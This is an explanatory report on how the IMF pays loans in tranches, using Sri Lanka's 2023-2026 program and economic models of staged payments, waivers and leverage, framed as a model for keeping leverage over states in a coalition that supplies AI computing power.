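# IMF loans paid in stages as a model for keeping leverage over members of an AI coalition

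## How the IMF pays out a loan in stages

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), an organisation of 191 member countries, lends to the governments of countries that are short of foreign currency. Such countries struggle to pay for imports or service their foreign debts, and private lenders have usually stopped lending to them by the time they turn to the IMF. In return for the money, the borrowing government agrees to change the policies that led to the shortage. Economists call tying payment to stated policies or results "conditionality".

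The IMF pays most loans in instalments, or tranches, and its Executive Board decides before each one whether the borrower has done enough to receive it. A government that drops the agreed policies partway through therefore loses the rest of the money, whereas it would have little to lose if it had received the full loan on the first day. A coalition of states that supplied its members with computing power for artificial intelligence would likewise lose leverage over a member once it had admitted and equipped it.

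### The Board, the two kinds of loan and the SDR

Each member pays a subscription, called its quota, which roughly reflects the size of its economy and determines both its votes and how much it can borrow. The Executive Board, which has 25 directors and is chaired by the Managing Director or a deputy, decides on loans. The United States, Japan, China and a few other large shareholders each have their own director. The remaining countries share directors in groups, as Sri Lanka does with India, Bangladesh and Bhutan. The United States holds about a sixth of the votes, enough to block the few decisions that need an 85 percent majority. A loan needs only a simple majority, and the directors nearly always decide by consensus.

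IMF staff negotiate with a government and write the reports on it, but they cannot release money themselves. Borrowers are represented on the Board, which makes that decision. The IMF's *Sri Lanka* (2026), a collection of the papers on the country's loan that the Board discussed in May 2026, includes a statement by the director who represents Sri Lanka, who called the country's performance robust.

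Ordinary lending draws on the quotas that members have paid in, and any member can apply for it. The borrower pays close to a market rate of interest, with a surcharge on large loans. Legally, the country buys dollars or euros from the IMF with its own currency and later buys that currency back, so the IMF calls its loan payments "purchases". Concessional lending comes from the separate Poverty Reduction and Growth Trust, which richer members finance and only low-income countries can use. The poorest of these countries pay no interest, and the others pay a reduced rate. Both kinds of loan normally come in tranches and follow the same rules on conditions.

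The IMF keeps its accounts in special drawing rights (SDRs). The SDR is a reserve asset that the IMF created in 1969 and that governments can exchange among themselves for hard currency, but in a loan it serves mostly as a unit of account. Its value is based on a basket of the dollar, euro, yuan, yen and pound, so the dollar value of a given SDR amount changes over time. The IMF's payment of SDR 508 million to Sri Lanka in May 2026 was worth about US$695 million, or US$1.37 per SDR. The next payment, in December, converted at about US$1.34 per SDR.

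### One turn of the cycle

Sri Lanka ran out of dollars in 2022 and defaulted on its foreign debt. On 20 March 2023 the IMF's Board approved a 48-month loan of SDR 2.286 billion, nearly four times the country's quota. The loan came under the Extended Fund Facility, which the IMF ordinarily uses for problems that take years to fix. Each stage that followed had the same steps.

IMF staff and the government first negotiate targets and reforms. The government sets these out in a letter of intent, usually with a longer memorandum on its policies and a technical annex that defines how to measure each number. The rules for this process are in the IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality*, a Board decision of September 2002 that still applies. They require the government to separate the conditions on which the money depends from the rest of its plans. They also define an arrangement as a Board decision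 that assures a member of access to money, up to a stated amount and for a stated period, on the terms of the decision. An arrangement is not an international agreement, so a government that loses a tranche has no contract to sue on, and the drafters of program documents must avoid contractual language.

Before the Board meets, the government may have to take certain steps, known as prior actions. The Board then approves the arrangement, and the IMF pays the first tranche. The government has no record yet of keeping promises within the program, so the IMF bases this payment on the government's prior actions and stated intentions.

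The next step is the test date, typically the last day of a half-year, when staff compare the economy's numbers with the agreed targets. Some weeks or months later, a staff mission visits the capital to review the results and negotiate the next round of commitments. If the two sides settle, they announce a staff-level agreement. This agreement is only a recommendation to the Board, though newspapers often report it as the IMF releasing money. The Board makes the final decision in a program review, usually held every six months. When it completes the review, the borrower can draw the next tranche at once.

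The test date that counted for Sri Lanka's combined fifth and sixth reviews was the end of December 2025. The mission ran from 25 March to 9 April 2026, and on its last day the IMF (2026) announced a staff-level agreement with two conditions. The government had to restore electricity and fuel prices that covered costs, and the Board had to complete a financing assurances review. In this extra step for borrowers behind on foreign debts, the Board checks that the rest of the money and the debt restructuring are in place. In mid-May the IMF's spokesperson, Julie Kozack, repeated that prior actions had to be completed before the Board considered the reviews (Farzan, 2026, *IMF Board Decision on Sri Lanka Expected Within Weeks*). The Board completed the reviews on 27 May.

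So nearly five months passed between the day of measurement and the payment. In that time, a war in the Middle East pushed up oil prices, and Sri Lanka's government held energy prices below cost. The December figures were too early to reflect these changes, but the Board could address them through prior actions, which let it set conditions on current policy.

The standard for completing a review also leaves room for judgment. The Board must be satisfied, based on the borrower's record and its new commitments, that the program "remains on track to achieve its objectives". When the Board completes a review, it usually also revises the conditions for the next one. In May 2026, for example, staff proposed adjusting Sri Lanka's targets for the budget surplus, tax revenue, currency reserves and social spending through the end of the year, because the war and a cyclone had changed what the country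 could manage.

### Which conditions stop the money

On its conditionality page, the IMF distinguishes conditions that require a formal waiver if a borrower misses them from conditions that count only in the overall assessment.

| Condition | What it requires | What follows if the borrower misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior action | A named step before the Board approves a loan or completes a review | The review does not go to the Board, so no payment |
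| Quantitative performance criterion | A number at the test date, such as a floor on currency reserves | Payment stops unless the Board grants a waiver |
| Continuous performance criterion | Constant restraint, such as no new arrears to foreign creditors | Payment stops unless the Board grants a waiver |
| Indicative target | A number that staff watch but that is too uncertain, or not critical enough, to be a criterion | No waiver needed; the Board weighs it in the review |
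| Structural benchmark | A reform, such as a new law or a pricing rule | No waiver needed; the Board weighs it in the review |

Performance criteria are supposed to be rare. Under the IMF's Guidelines, each one must be objectively monitorable by staff, reasonably within the government's direct or indirect control, and so important that missing it should interrupt payment. The IMF can also upgrade an indicative target to a performance criterion, as it did with Sri Lanka's floor on tax revenue from the second review.

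Sri Lanka had an indicative target for social support spending, a floor meant to protect the poor during the cuts. The IMF's 2026 report shows that the government missed it at five consecutive test dates, from December 2023 to September 2025. Over the same period, the Board completed three reviews and paid three tranches. Some of the misses were narrow, and the report attributes the latest ones to administrative delays. Still, a borrower judging only by the payments would have concluded that this target did not matter much.

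Benchmarks work in a similar way, except that the IMF can turn a missed benchmark into a prior action, which must be completed before the next payment. Of the 22 reforms due by the end of February 2026, Sri Lanka had carried out 16, some of them late. It achieved the aims of two more by other routes, such as changing the electricity regulator's rules instead of amending the law. The other misses included the two benchmarks on pricing fuel and electricity at cost. Neither miss needed a waiver, but the IMF made both benchmarks into prior actions. The regulator had to issue a new electricity tariff, and the cabinet had to publish a decision that put fuel subsidies on the budget and ended them by September. Failure to do either could have blocked a payment of SDR 508 million. A condition's formal category therefore sets only the minimum consequence of a miss, and the IMF can impose a stricter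 condition at the next review if it considers the reform important enough.

Sri Lanka's central bank targets inflation, so the program also contains a consultation clause in place of an ordinary criterion on monetary policy. If inflation leaves an inner band, the central bank consults IMF staff. If it leaves a wider outer band, the central bank has to explain itself to the Board. Around the turn of 2026, inflation fell below the inner band, which led only to a consultation with staff.

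### Waivers

If a borrower misses a performance criterion, the Board can still complete the review by granting a waiver, and it often does. Under the IMF's Guidelines, the Board must be satisfied that the program will still succeed, either because the miss was minor or temporary or because the government has taken corrective action. A second kind of waiver applies when the figures for a test date aren't ready. The Board can then set the criterion aside for that review, provided there is no clear evidence that the borrower missed it.

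The case that came up in May 2026 involved a small, unintentional breach. Sri Lanka had agreed not to build up new arrears to foreign creditors at any time during the program. But a cybercrime caused it to miss scheduled debt payments, and from November 2025 it owed the government of Australia US$2.5 million in arrears, or 0.002 percent of Sri Lanka's annual output. Sri Lanka asked for a waiver on the grounds that the breach was small and that the government would introduce new payment procedures by June and a new debt-management system by August. IMF staff supported the request. They also proposed modifying the criterion, since parliament had to pass a supplementary budget before the government could pay Australia back.

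The public record is less clear about a second breach, about six months after the first. In their staff report, completed on 13 May, the IMF's economists wrote that Sri Lanka had imposed no import restrictions to protect its balance of payments since the program began. On 15 May a 50 percent surcharge on the import duty on motor vehicles took effect. Sri Lanka's director said the government meant it to relieve "immediate pressure on the balance of payments". In its press release on the 27 May Board meeting, the IMF (2026) listed two continuous criteria as missed, one on arrears and one on import restrictions. The surcharge almost certainly broke the second. The published request was for a waiver for the arrears only. The IMF's rules also required one for the import breach, so the Board presumably granted it, but the press release does not mention it.

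The Board can waive a breach only if it knows about it. Sri Lanka had earlier made errors in reporting its unpaid domestic bills to the IMF, and the IMF had paid out tranches based on the wrong figures. It calls such payments "non-complying purchases". The government took corrective steps, including a rule that ministries enter each purchase order in a central system within 15 days. The new reporting soon revealed another unpaid bill, of about US$5,000 for software. These errors don't look like a serious attempt at concealment, but they show that the IMF relies on the borrower's own numbers when it pays out a loan.

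### When a review does not happen

If the Board does not complete a review, the borrower cannot draw the tranche, but it may still be able to get the money later. The IMF and the government may agree on new measures and complete the review late, combine it with the next one and pay both tranches together, or spread the unpaid amount over the remaining dates. The Board can extend the arrangement to allow time for this. Once the arrangement expires or the government cancels it, the undrawn balance lapses, and the country would have to negotiate a new loan to get the money.

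The IMF can delay a review for reasons other than punishing a borrower, so late reviews are not a reliable measure of disobedience. Sri Lanka's fifth review was nearly complete when Cyclone Ditwah struck on 28 November 2025. The IMF (2025) postponed the review to assess how the damage affected the program, and meanwhile approved US$206 million through a separate emergency instrument.

When a country's program has gone seriously off track, the IMF can offer a staff-monitored program. The government agrees on targets with IMF staff, who check its progress much as they would under a loan. The IMF lends no money under a staff-monitored program, and its Board does not endorse it, though a newer variant does involve the Board. If the government keeps its word for some months, it can use that record to ask for a new arrangement.

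### How the rules took shape

The IMF's stand-by arrangements of the early 1950s were more like a line of credit that a country could draw on when it needed to. In the mid-1950s the IMF began to release some of these loans in instalments, first to borrowers in Latin America, and it soon required borrowers to meet targets to receive them. After a review in 1968, the Board made instalments and targets standard for all but the smallest stand-by arrangements, and in 1979 it issued its first general guidelines.

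Until the early 1980s the conditions mostly concerned budgets, credit and exchange rates. They then multiplied as the IMF lent more to poor countries and, after the fall of communism, to countries that were building market economies. These countries' problems lay in tax offices, state companies and banking laws, so the conditions began to cover those too. By 2000 the IMF was trying to reduce the number of conditions, and in 2002 this effort led to new Guidelines that replaced the 1979 ones. The IMF's *Operational Guidance Note on Program Design and Conditionality* (2024) lists five principles behind the 2002 Guidelines: national ownership of the reforms, parsimony in setting conditions, fitting the program to the country, coordination with other institutions, and clarity about what the conditions are. The Guidelines also rule out making IMF payments depend directly on another organisation's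 decisions. The IMF may take the World Bank's advice on a condition, but only the IMF's own Board can stop a payment.

The last large change came on 1 May 2009, when the IMF abolished structural performance criteria for all its loans. Until then, a reform could itself be a performance criterion, so a government that failed to pass a banking law by a certain date, for example, needed a waiver to get its money. Reforms have since been benchmarks, which the Board judges as a group during the review. This gives governments some room to carry out reforms late or differently. A missed reform no longer stops a payment automatically, so the IMF has to choose to withhold the money.

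### Two departures from the fixed schedule

When a reform matters more than its timing, the Guidelines allow for a floating tranche, a payment that the borrower receives whenever it carries out the reform. This lets parliament take its time over a bill without disrupting the whole program, and the government can present the timing as its own choice. The drawback is that only the borrower's wish for the money pushes it to act. The IMF's drafters expected floating tranches to apply mainly to structural performance criteria, which ceased to exist in 2009, so the provision now has little to apply to.

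The Flexible Credit Line goes much further, letting a country draw the whole amount at any time once the Board admits it, with no tranches or policy targets. To be admitted, the country has to show a very strong economic record. The IMF created the line in March 2009, during the financial crisis, for countries with sound policies that wanted insurance against a panic. Mexico, Poland and Colombia were the first to use it. An arrangement lasts one or two years, and in a two-year one the Board checks after twelve months that the country still qualifies.

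Under this design, the IMF does all its screening before it approves the loan. This suits a borrower that would behave well without the loan, since instalments would only make it less certain that the money would arrive in an emergency. The design is poorly suited to a borrower whose conduct is in doubt, because once that country had drawn the full sum, the IMF could do little beyond refusing to renew.

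### What was left to withhold from Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka's loan has the opposite design, with equal payments over four years. The total of SDR 2.286 billion divides into nine tranches of SDR 254 million, one at approval and eight after reviews. The IMF paid the fifth tranche when it completed the fourth review in July 2025, bringing the total paid to SDR 1.27 billion (IMF, 2025). The Central Bank of Sri Lanka (2026) counted the double payment of May 2026 as the sixth and seventh tranches.

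| Board decision | Paid on completion (SDR million) | Paid in total (SDR million) | Left to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth review, July 2025 | 254 | 1,270 | 44% |
| Fifth and sixth reviews, May 2026 | 508 | 1,778 | 22% |
| Seventh review, December 2026 | 254 | 2,032 | 11% |

After the May meeting, the IMF had SDR 508 million left to hold back, about 22 percent of the loan. At that day's exchange rate, this was roughly a tenth of Sri Lanka's currency reserves at the end of 2025, a significant sum but hardly decisive. A broken program might have cost Sri Lanka more, because a failed review could have frightened off some of the other lenders. For 2027, IMF staff expected US$350 million from the IMF, US$571 million from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, and US$1.5 billion from selling government bonds to private investors. The other lenders would each have made their own decision,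 however, so the IMF could neither promise their money nor threaten to withhold it.

The seventh review went more slowly. After a mission from 10 to 23 September 2026, the IMF (2026) announced only that talks would continue. The two sides kept negotiating by video and reached a staff-level agreement on 4 October, according to Onlanka's *IMF reaches staff-level agreement on Sri Lanka's seventh EFF review*. CNA's *IMF, Sri Lanka strike staff-level pact on funding of $345 million* reports that the main remaining hurdle was for the government to present parliament with a 2027 budget in line with the program.

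The government presented it, and the Board completed the review at the start of December. By then Sri Lanka had missed three criteria. It had again breached the two continuous ones, on foreign arrears and import restrictions, and its currency reserves were below the floor at the end of June. Onlanka's *IMF clears US$340 Million for Sri Lanka after seventh review* reports that the Board waived all three, on the grounds that the breaches were temporary or minor and the government had taken corrective steps. The IMF had rated the program "generally strong" in May but now rated it "broadly satisfactory", and the acting chair of the meeting, Kenji Okamura, said reform had slowed.

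One tranche remains, and the program ends in March 2027 unless the Board extends it, according to ETV Bharat's *IMF Approves USD 340 Million Funding For Sri Lanka* (2026). Sri Lanka may have eased off as the share of the loan still to be paid out fell from 44 percent to 11. Its record may also reflect the cyclone and oil shock it went through over the same months, which would have strained its reserves under any payment schedule. One loan isn't enough evidence to separate the two explanations.

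## What formal models say about paying in stages

In a formal model, an economist can leave out shocks like Sri Lanka's and change only the payment schedule. The result proves nothing about a real borrower, but it helps identify what a schedule needs before the threat to withhold payments gives the recipient a reason to comply.

### When compliance pays

Suppose a provider delivers a benefit in stages. At each stage the recipient decides whether to meet the provider's conditions. Meeting them costs the recipient c. For a government this cost is often political, such as the votes it loses by raising electricity prices. If the recipient meets the conditions, it receives that stage's benefit, b, and moves to the next stage. W is the value of the benefits it then expects from later stages, minus the costs it expects in those stages. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, converts W to its value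 today.

A recipient that misses the conditions saves c. With probability q, the provider then stops this payment and every later one. Otherwise it pays as if the recipient had met them.

Compliance is therefore worth b + δW − c to the recipient, and non-compliance is worth (1 − q)(b + δW). The recipient complies when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

c ≤ q(b + δW)

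The right-hand side is the provider's leverage, which is what the recipient would lose multiplied by the probability of losing it. A provider can raise it by paying more now, promising more later, or making a cutoff more certain.

### One total, three schedules

The table shows the leverage at each stage under three schedules, each paying a total of 100 over five stages, with a cost of 12 at each stage and no discounting (δ = 1). The recipient complies at any stage where the leverage is 12 or more.

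| Stage | Tranches of 20, q = 1 | Tranches of 20, q = 0.5 | Tranches of 60, 10, 10, 10, 10, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 27 | 60 |
| 2 | 44 | 23 | 10 (fails) |
| 3 | 36 | 19 | 10 (fails) |
| 4 | 28 | 15 | 10 (fails) |
| 5 | 20 | 10 (fails) | 10 (fails) |

The calculation has to start at the last stage, because W at any stage depends on what the recipient will do afterwards. If the tranches are equal and payments are certain to stop when the recipient doesn't comply, the recipient at stage 5 can earn 20 at a cost of 12, so it complies and keeps 8. That 8 is W at stage 4, where the recipient therefore has 28 at stake. The amount at stake is 8 larger at each earlier stage, so the recipient complies at every stage.

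If the provider stops paying after only half of breaches (q = 0.5), the recipient's expected loss from cheating at stage 5 is 10, less than the 12 it saves by skipping the conditions. It therefore skips them and takes an even chance of still receiving the 20. At stage 4 the expected loss is half of 30, or 15, which is enough to make it comply. So the recipient complies four times and cheats once, and it could have planned this when it signed. A q below 1 is realistic, at least for minor breaches, as Sri Lanka's waivers show.

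The front-loaded schedule fails even though the provider is sure to stop paying if the recipient doesn't comply. At stage 5 the recipient would have to spend 12 to earn 10, so it doesn't comply. At stage 4 it faces the same loss and has no later gains to protect, so it doesn't comply then either. The same reasoning applies to stages 3 and 2. The provider therefore pays 60 for one round of compliance.

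### The last tranche and the case for back-loading

No payment follows the last tranche, so it has to be large enough on its own. It must satisfy b ≥ c/q, which means at least 24 when q is 0.5. Moving one unit from each of the first four tranches to the fifth (19, 19, 19, 19, 24) is just enough to fix the second schedule.

A provider can go further by paying 10 four times and then 60. Every stage then holds as long as q is at least about 0.23, compared with 0.6 for equal tranches. The final 60 is part of W at every earlier stage, so it gives the recipient a reason to comply five times, rather than only once as it would if the provider paid it first.

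No schedule preserves leverage after the final payment, because b and W are then both zero and the leverage is zero for any value of q. A government can repeal a tax law the month after it receives the last tranche. The provider can offer a follow-on loan, which gives the recipient something to lose at the old final stage, but this leverage also ends with the new loan's final payment.

Back-loading also makes the recipient wait, which is hard for a government that has run out of dollars. It needs fuel and medicine this month, and money three years away is worth much less to it. Suppose it halves the value of a payment for each stage it has to wait (δ = 0.5). Under the schedule of 10, 10, 10, 10, 60 with a certain stop, its stake at stage 1 is 11.25 against a cost of 12, so it wouldn't start. With equal tranches, the same government would comply throughout. This is a reason to pay a crisis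 borrower a good part of the money early, even though doing so weakens the provider's hold later. A country that wanted computing power for growth rather than rescue could probably accept a later schedule.

### Gradual exchange with no one to enforce it

The idea of splitting a bargain to make it safe predates the formal models. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two parties who are each willing to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever goes second is tempted to keep the money, and since both know this, they may never agree. If they divide the gift into many small ones, each can test the other while risking only one small contribution. Schelling also thought small deals could serve as practice for a large one, because each side learns that the other values being trusted.

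His example is weak if both parties know which contribution is last. Neither has a reason to make that contribution, so neither loses anything by skipping the one before it. If both reason strictly backward in this way, neither contributes at all.

In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) found a related failure between two partners who take turns paying into a shared project. Because neither can recover what it has put in, projects worth more than they cost may go unfinished. The failure disappears in a second version, the subscription game, where the partners only pledge money and pay if and when the pledges cover the full cost. The problem therefore comes from spending that a partner can't take back if the other stops. An undrawn IMF tranche is closer to a pledge, but the borrower has already carried out its prior actions by the time the Board meets.

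*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two players who each choose a level of cooperation, which they can raise or maintain but never lower. Each player's cooperation benefits the other but leaves the player who provides it worse off. Disarmament is one of the paper's examples, since a country can't easily rebuild complex weapons that it has destroyed. If one player cheats, the other can't undo its own past steps and can only punish the cheater by cancelling future increases.

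The players therefore can't jump to full cooperation or take a known last step, since either would leave no further increase to cancel. In any equilibrium with some cooperation, the level of cooperation keeps rising but never reaches its limit. If payoffs change smoothly with the level of cooperation, that limit is below the efficient level, however patient the players are. This is because, near the efficient level, one more joint step brings the pair almost nothing, while a player still benefits significantly from skipping its own share.

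Lockwood and Thomas give a numerical example in which a player's own level of cooperation, x, reduces its payoff by x²/2, and the other player's level, y, raises it by y. The best common level is 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best path the players can sustain starts at 0.4 and rises gradually towards 0.8. The limit moves closer to 1 as the players become more patient, but never reaches it. If the players could reverse their steps, sufficiently patient ones could cooperate fully from the start, because each could threaten to withdraw all its cooperation.

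The IMF's position is better than this in one respect: its borrower acts first and receives the money after a review, so the last tranche can still enforce the last condition. But once the government has spent the money, the payment is as irreversible as the destruction of a weapon, while the government can still undo most of its reforms.

### Ray on why good terms come later

Much of the trouble so far comes from ending the relationship at a fixed date. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied a relationship with no end date. The principal always keeps the current agreement but may decline to make another, while the agent may break the current agreement whenever it would gain by doing so. Both see everything that happens. Ray proved that every efficient arrangement of this kind moves, after a finite time, to the self-enforcing terms that are best for the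 agent.

In his lending example, a lender advances working capital each period and asks for repayment at the end of it. A borrower that refuses keeps that period's output but loses the relationship, and afterward has only its next-best option. The loans start small and grow each period, and at first the borrower hands over everything it produces with them. Later the loans settle at a constant, larger size, and the borrower repays only the loan and the lender's normal return and keeps the rest.

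The argument for this order starts with a lender that still expects a profit at some future date. The lender could promise the borrower part of that profit in exchange for a larger payment now. The borrower would then have more to lose in the meantime, so the lender could safely make a larger loan, and both could end up better off. An arrangement that leaves such a swap unused is inefficient, and swaps remain possible until the lender expects no further profit.

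The length of the first phase depends on the borrower's bargaining power. A borrower that can dictate terms skips it and starts on the good terms. A government in crisis is the borrower least able to wait, but it has little bargaining power, so the model would predict a long first phase for it.

Ray's result supports back-loading an IMF program less than it first appears to. His borrower behaves in the later phase because the good terms continue indefinitely, but a four-year program ends even if its final payment is large. Once the generous phase is due, the principal is also tempted to drop this agent and start again with a new one on the harsh early terms. Ray concedes that if a principal can do this freely, the terms have to be the same at every date. Back-loading becomes possible if finding a new partner is difficult, or if other agents can see how the principal treated the first one.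 The IMF meets the second condition fairly well, since its borrowers can read its Board decisions.

In Thomas and Worrall's *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints*, both parties invest and either can seize the joint output. The arrangement again becomes constant in the long run, though both may invest less than they should.

### A provider that would rather pay

The small model takes q as given, but much of the theory of aid is about why q may be close to zero. The best-known argument, in Jakob Svensson's *When is foreign aid policy credible?* (1997), starts from a donor that gives aid because it cares about the poor.

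In an invented example, a donor promises a government 20 if it reforms, and the government does not reform. Keeping the money is worth 20 to the donor, but paying anyway would relieve hardship, which is worth 30 to it, so it pays. The government could foresee this, so q was zero from the start and the government never had a reason to reform. In Svensson's terms, the contract is not time-consistent, meaning that the donor no longer wants to carry it out when the time comes.

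One of Svensson's remedies is for the donor to hand part of its budget to an international agency that cares less about poverty. If this agency values the same relief at only 15, it will keep the 20. The government then believes the threat and reforms, and the poor can be better off than under the kinder donor. His other remedy is to tie aid to particular projects.

Svensson (2003), in *Why conditional aid does not work*, proposed a different fix, in which the donor commits a sum to a group of countries and divides it according to how well each performs relative to the others. A payment refused to one country goes to another that also needs it, so the donor gives up much less by refusing. Comparing the countries would also keep a shock that hit them all equally from affecting how the money is divided. The IMF would find this scheme harder to use because it promises each borrower its own amount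 for its own crisis.

The IMF's reluctance could instead come from concern for its own reputation. Marchesi and Sabani (2004), in *IMF concern for reputation and conditional lending failure*, argued that the IMF's role as lender conflicts with its role of reporting on whether the borrower's reforms are working. Stopping a loan means admitting that earlier judgments about the borrower were too favourable, so an IMF that wants to look like a good monitor may keep paying to hide the mistake. If so, the problem should get worse as a program goes on, because a late stop discredits more past reviews than an early one. In the small model, this would lower q in the later stages, when W is already running out.

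Schelling argued that a government receiving American aid might not believe a threat to end it outright, because doing so would obviously hurt both governments. He suggested answering each small misuse of funds with a small cut, never large enough to leave the recipient helpless. If a lapse saves the recipient 2 units, a cut of 3 is enough to deter it when the recipient is sure the cut will follow, while a threat to end all aid won't deter it if nobody expects that to happen.

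Small penalties cannot enforce large conditions, however. If the provider withholds only the current tranche and keeps paying later ones, W drops out and the rule becomes c ≤ qb. With equal tranches of 20 and q at 0.5, every stage would then fail. A late review that still ends in full payment is an even smaller penalty than a lost tranche.

Back-loading makes this dilemma worse, since the provider has to be willing to refuse the largest payment. A recipient can also deliberately make refusal harder. Schelling borrowed the term "coercive deficiency" for an agency that spends its annual budget early so that nobody can refuse it more money. A government that let its currency reserves run down before a review would make it similarly hard for the IMF to refuse a payment.

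Schelling's other advice was to leave as little room for discretion as possible. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for postwar Europe, said it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. The announcement was hard to believe because the agency had not fixed what each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had gained or lost by its conduct. By this reasoning, the IMF weakened its threat when it abolished structural performance criteria in 2009, though the Board can now more easily excuse a government that had bad luck.

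### Conditions as a test of the borrower

Conditions may also be useful before the first tranche is paid, if they deter governments that don't intend to keep their word. In *IMF Conditionality as a Screening Device*, Marchesi and Thomas (1999) modelled a creditor who is willing to forgive some debt, but only for a country that will use the relief to invest and repay. Each country knows whether it will do so, but the creditor doesn't. A country can signal that it will by buying back some of its own debt or, if it lacks the money, by taking on an IMF program in return for debt relief and possibly a loan. The program works as a test if only countries that plan to invest find it worthwhile.

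The payment schedule affects whether such a test works. Suppose each stage costs a willing government the usual 12 and an unwilling one 25. If the tranches are all 20 and the provider is certain to stop paying after a missed condition, the unwilling government can't gain by entering, because meeting each set of conditions costs it more than the tranche pays. If the provider instead pays 60 at the start, the unwilling government will meet the first set of conditions, take a profit of 35 and leave. Equal tranches also fail as a test if q is only 0.5, because the unwilling government can then sign up, ignore every condition and expect to collect about 19 before the provider cuts it off.

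In a working paper on the IMF's financial role, Jeanne, Ostry and Zettelmeyer studied a test that a country takes before any crisis. In their model, ordinary conditions bring private capital back and ensure that the IMF gets repaid. A government may still do too little to prevent a crisis, because it ignores the harm to its neighbours or cares too little about future costs. Lending only to countries that have made an effort at prevention removes this problem, and the Flexible Credit Line roughly follows this design. However, the IMF would face pressure to rescue a country that failed the test, so this design also has a credibility problem.

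### Groups that can block a reform

In the models so far, one decision-maker bears the whole cost c. Drazen (2002), in *Conditionality and Ownership in IMF Lending*, separated a government that wants reform from the domestic groups that oppose it. He wanted to explain why a government that already wants the reforms would need conditions, given "ownership", the IMF's word for a country's own commitment to its program. His answer is that a government can be committed to a program when its country is not, and that conditions can then matter even when the government and the IMF agree on every goal.

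Suppose, for example, that a government wants a reform that a group in parliament would lose 8 from. The same group gains 10 when the government spends a tranche. If the IMF pays the tranche regardless, the group blocks the reform, avoiding the loss of 8 and still gaining 10. If the tranche depends on the reform, blocking it would save the group 8 but forfeit 10, so the condition leads the group to let the bill through.

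*What Determines the Implementation of IMF Programs?* (Arpac, Bird and Mandilaras, 2006) credits Drazen, and also Mayer and Mourmouras, with the theory that special interests able to veto reform decide whether a program goes ahead. In one family of such models, a lobby and the IMF each offer the government something in return for the policy they want, and the government weighs the two offers. The IMF is at a disadvantage over time because the lobby will still be there after the IMF's offer lapses with the last tranche.

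The theory is hard to test because nobody observes c directly. Arpac and colleagues point out that one well-organised group may be a bigger obstacle than many disorganised ones, and that the opponents may be in another ministry. They also doubt that a larger loan always helps, because it gives the government more money to compensate the losers but may also let the government put off the adjustment. The small model includes only the first effect.

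*The failure of aid and adjustment policies in sub-Saharan Africa* models aid as a game in which donor and recipient each try to get the most from the aid and its conditions. Compensation is central to the model, which predicts that recipients will generally break conditions without penalty unless someone compensates the losers or the policies visibly work. The paper names Uganda, Mauritius and Ghana as the African cases where these requirements held. These cases fit the prediction, but three successes chosen after the outcomes were known are fairly weak support.

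### Bad luck, new governments and willing borrowers

Neither Ray nor Lockwood and Thomas allow for bad luck, since their players observe each other's actions perfectly. The IMF instead sees a reserve figure that depends on both the government's effort and the price of oil. Suppose a recipient that complies still misses the target with probability p, and the provider treats every miss alike. The rule becomes c ≤ q(1 − p)(b + δW). If the tranches are equal and the provider always stops paying after a miss, the rule fails at the last stage once p exceeds 0.4, because a government that will probably lose the money anyway has little reason to try. The provider should therefore waive misses caused by bad luck and punish only those caused by bad faith, if it can tell them apart. If it can't, each waiver it grants for a real shock also makes cheating safer.

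The recipient also stays the same throughout the small model, but governments lose elections. A government that expects to be gone by the next review cares little about W, which is equivalent to a low δ. With equal tranches and q at 0.5, stage 4 fails if δ drops below 0.4. The next government may face a different c, and it did not make the promises. Arpac and colleagues think elections could either raise or lower the chance that a loan is stopped. A government may spend freely before an election, but it may also fear the embarrassment of a failed program, and the IMF may hesitate to stop a loan when that could look like taking sides.

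If the recipient could get help worth v from another lender after a stop, it would lose less, and the rule becomes c ≤ q(b + δW − v). In the schedule with equal tranches and a certain stop, the rule fails at the last stage if the outside offer is worth more than 8. Ray includes such an outside option. These options have grown in practice, and a review of aid conditionality by the Swedish Expert Group for Aid Studies (2023) concluded that competition from new donors has made policy conditions less effective.

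Sometimes the borrower wants the required policy enough that c is zero or negative, and it complies even if q is zero. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean that the threat to withhold works, or that the IMF asked for things the government had already decided to do. A government may even seek out conditions. Dhonte (1997), in *Conditionality as an Instrument of Borrower Credibility*, saw them as a way for a government to make its promises believable to others, such as investors who have heard such promises before.

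The conditions themselves may change how much a government wants the policy. *IMF Conditionality and Ownership* (Konstantinidis and Reinsberg 2019) models a government that draws conclusions from how detailed the IMF's demands are and from their pace and order. This crowds out the government's own commitment. If the model is right, c is not fixed, and an extra condition can make the existing ones harder to meet.

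## What the IMF's own records show about compliance, waivers and completion

The formal models don't show how often borrowers keep their commitments, or how often the IMF stops paying when they don't. IMF staff record part of the answer in the Monitoring of Fund Arrangements (MONA) database, which lists each program's conditions and whether the borrower met them. Every few years they use it to assess the IMF's lending as a whole. The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) covers 133 programs that were under way between September 2011 and the end of 2017. Of these, 81 came under the facilities for low-income countries and 52 under those open to every member. Twelve of the 133 involved policy advice and monitoring without a loan, so the IMF had no tranche to withhold.

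### Nine targets in ten

At face value, borrowers mostly do what they agreed to do. They met around 90 percent of their quantitative performance criteria and carried out around 80 percent of their structural conditions. Both rates were broadly in line with the previous review, which covered 159 programs from 2002 to September 2011.

The structural rate overstates how well countries met their deadlines, because staff counted late reforms as implemented and delays had become more common. But the chart comparing the two periods leaves out prior actions, which would have raised the rate because no review goes ahead without them. Sri Lanka's rate of 73 percent in February 2026 looks fairly ordinary by this standard. It rises to 82 percent if the count includes two reforms whose aims the country achieved in other ways.

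The same chart groups criteria that the Board waived with other misses, so it gives no separate waiver rate. But MONA's results come from completed reviews, so the Board must have waived most of the 10 percent of criteria that borrowers missed.

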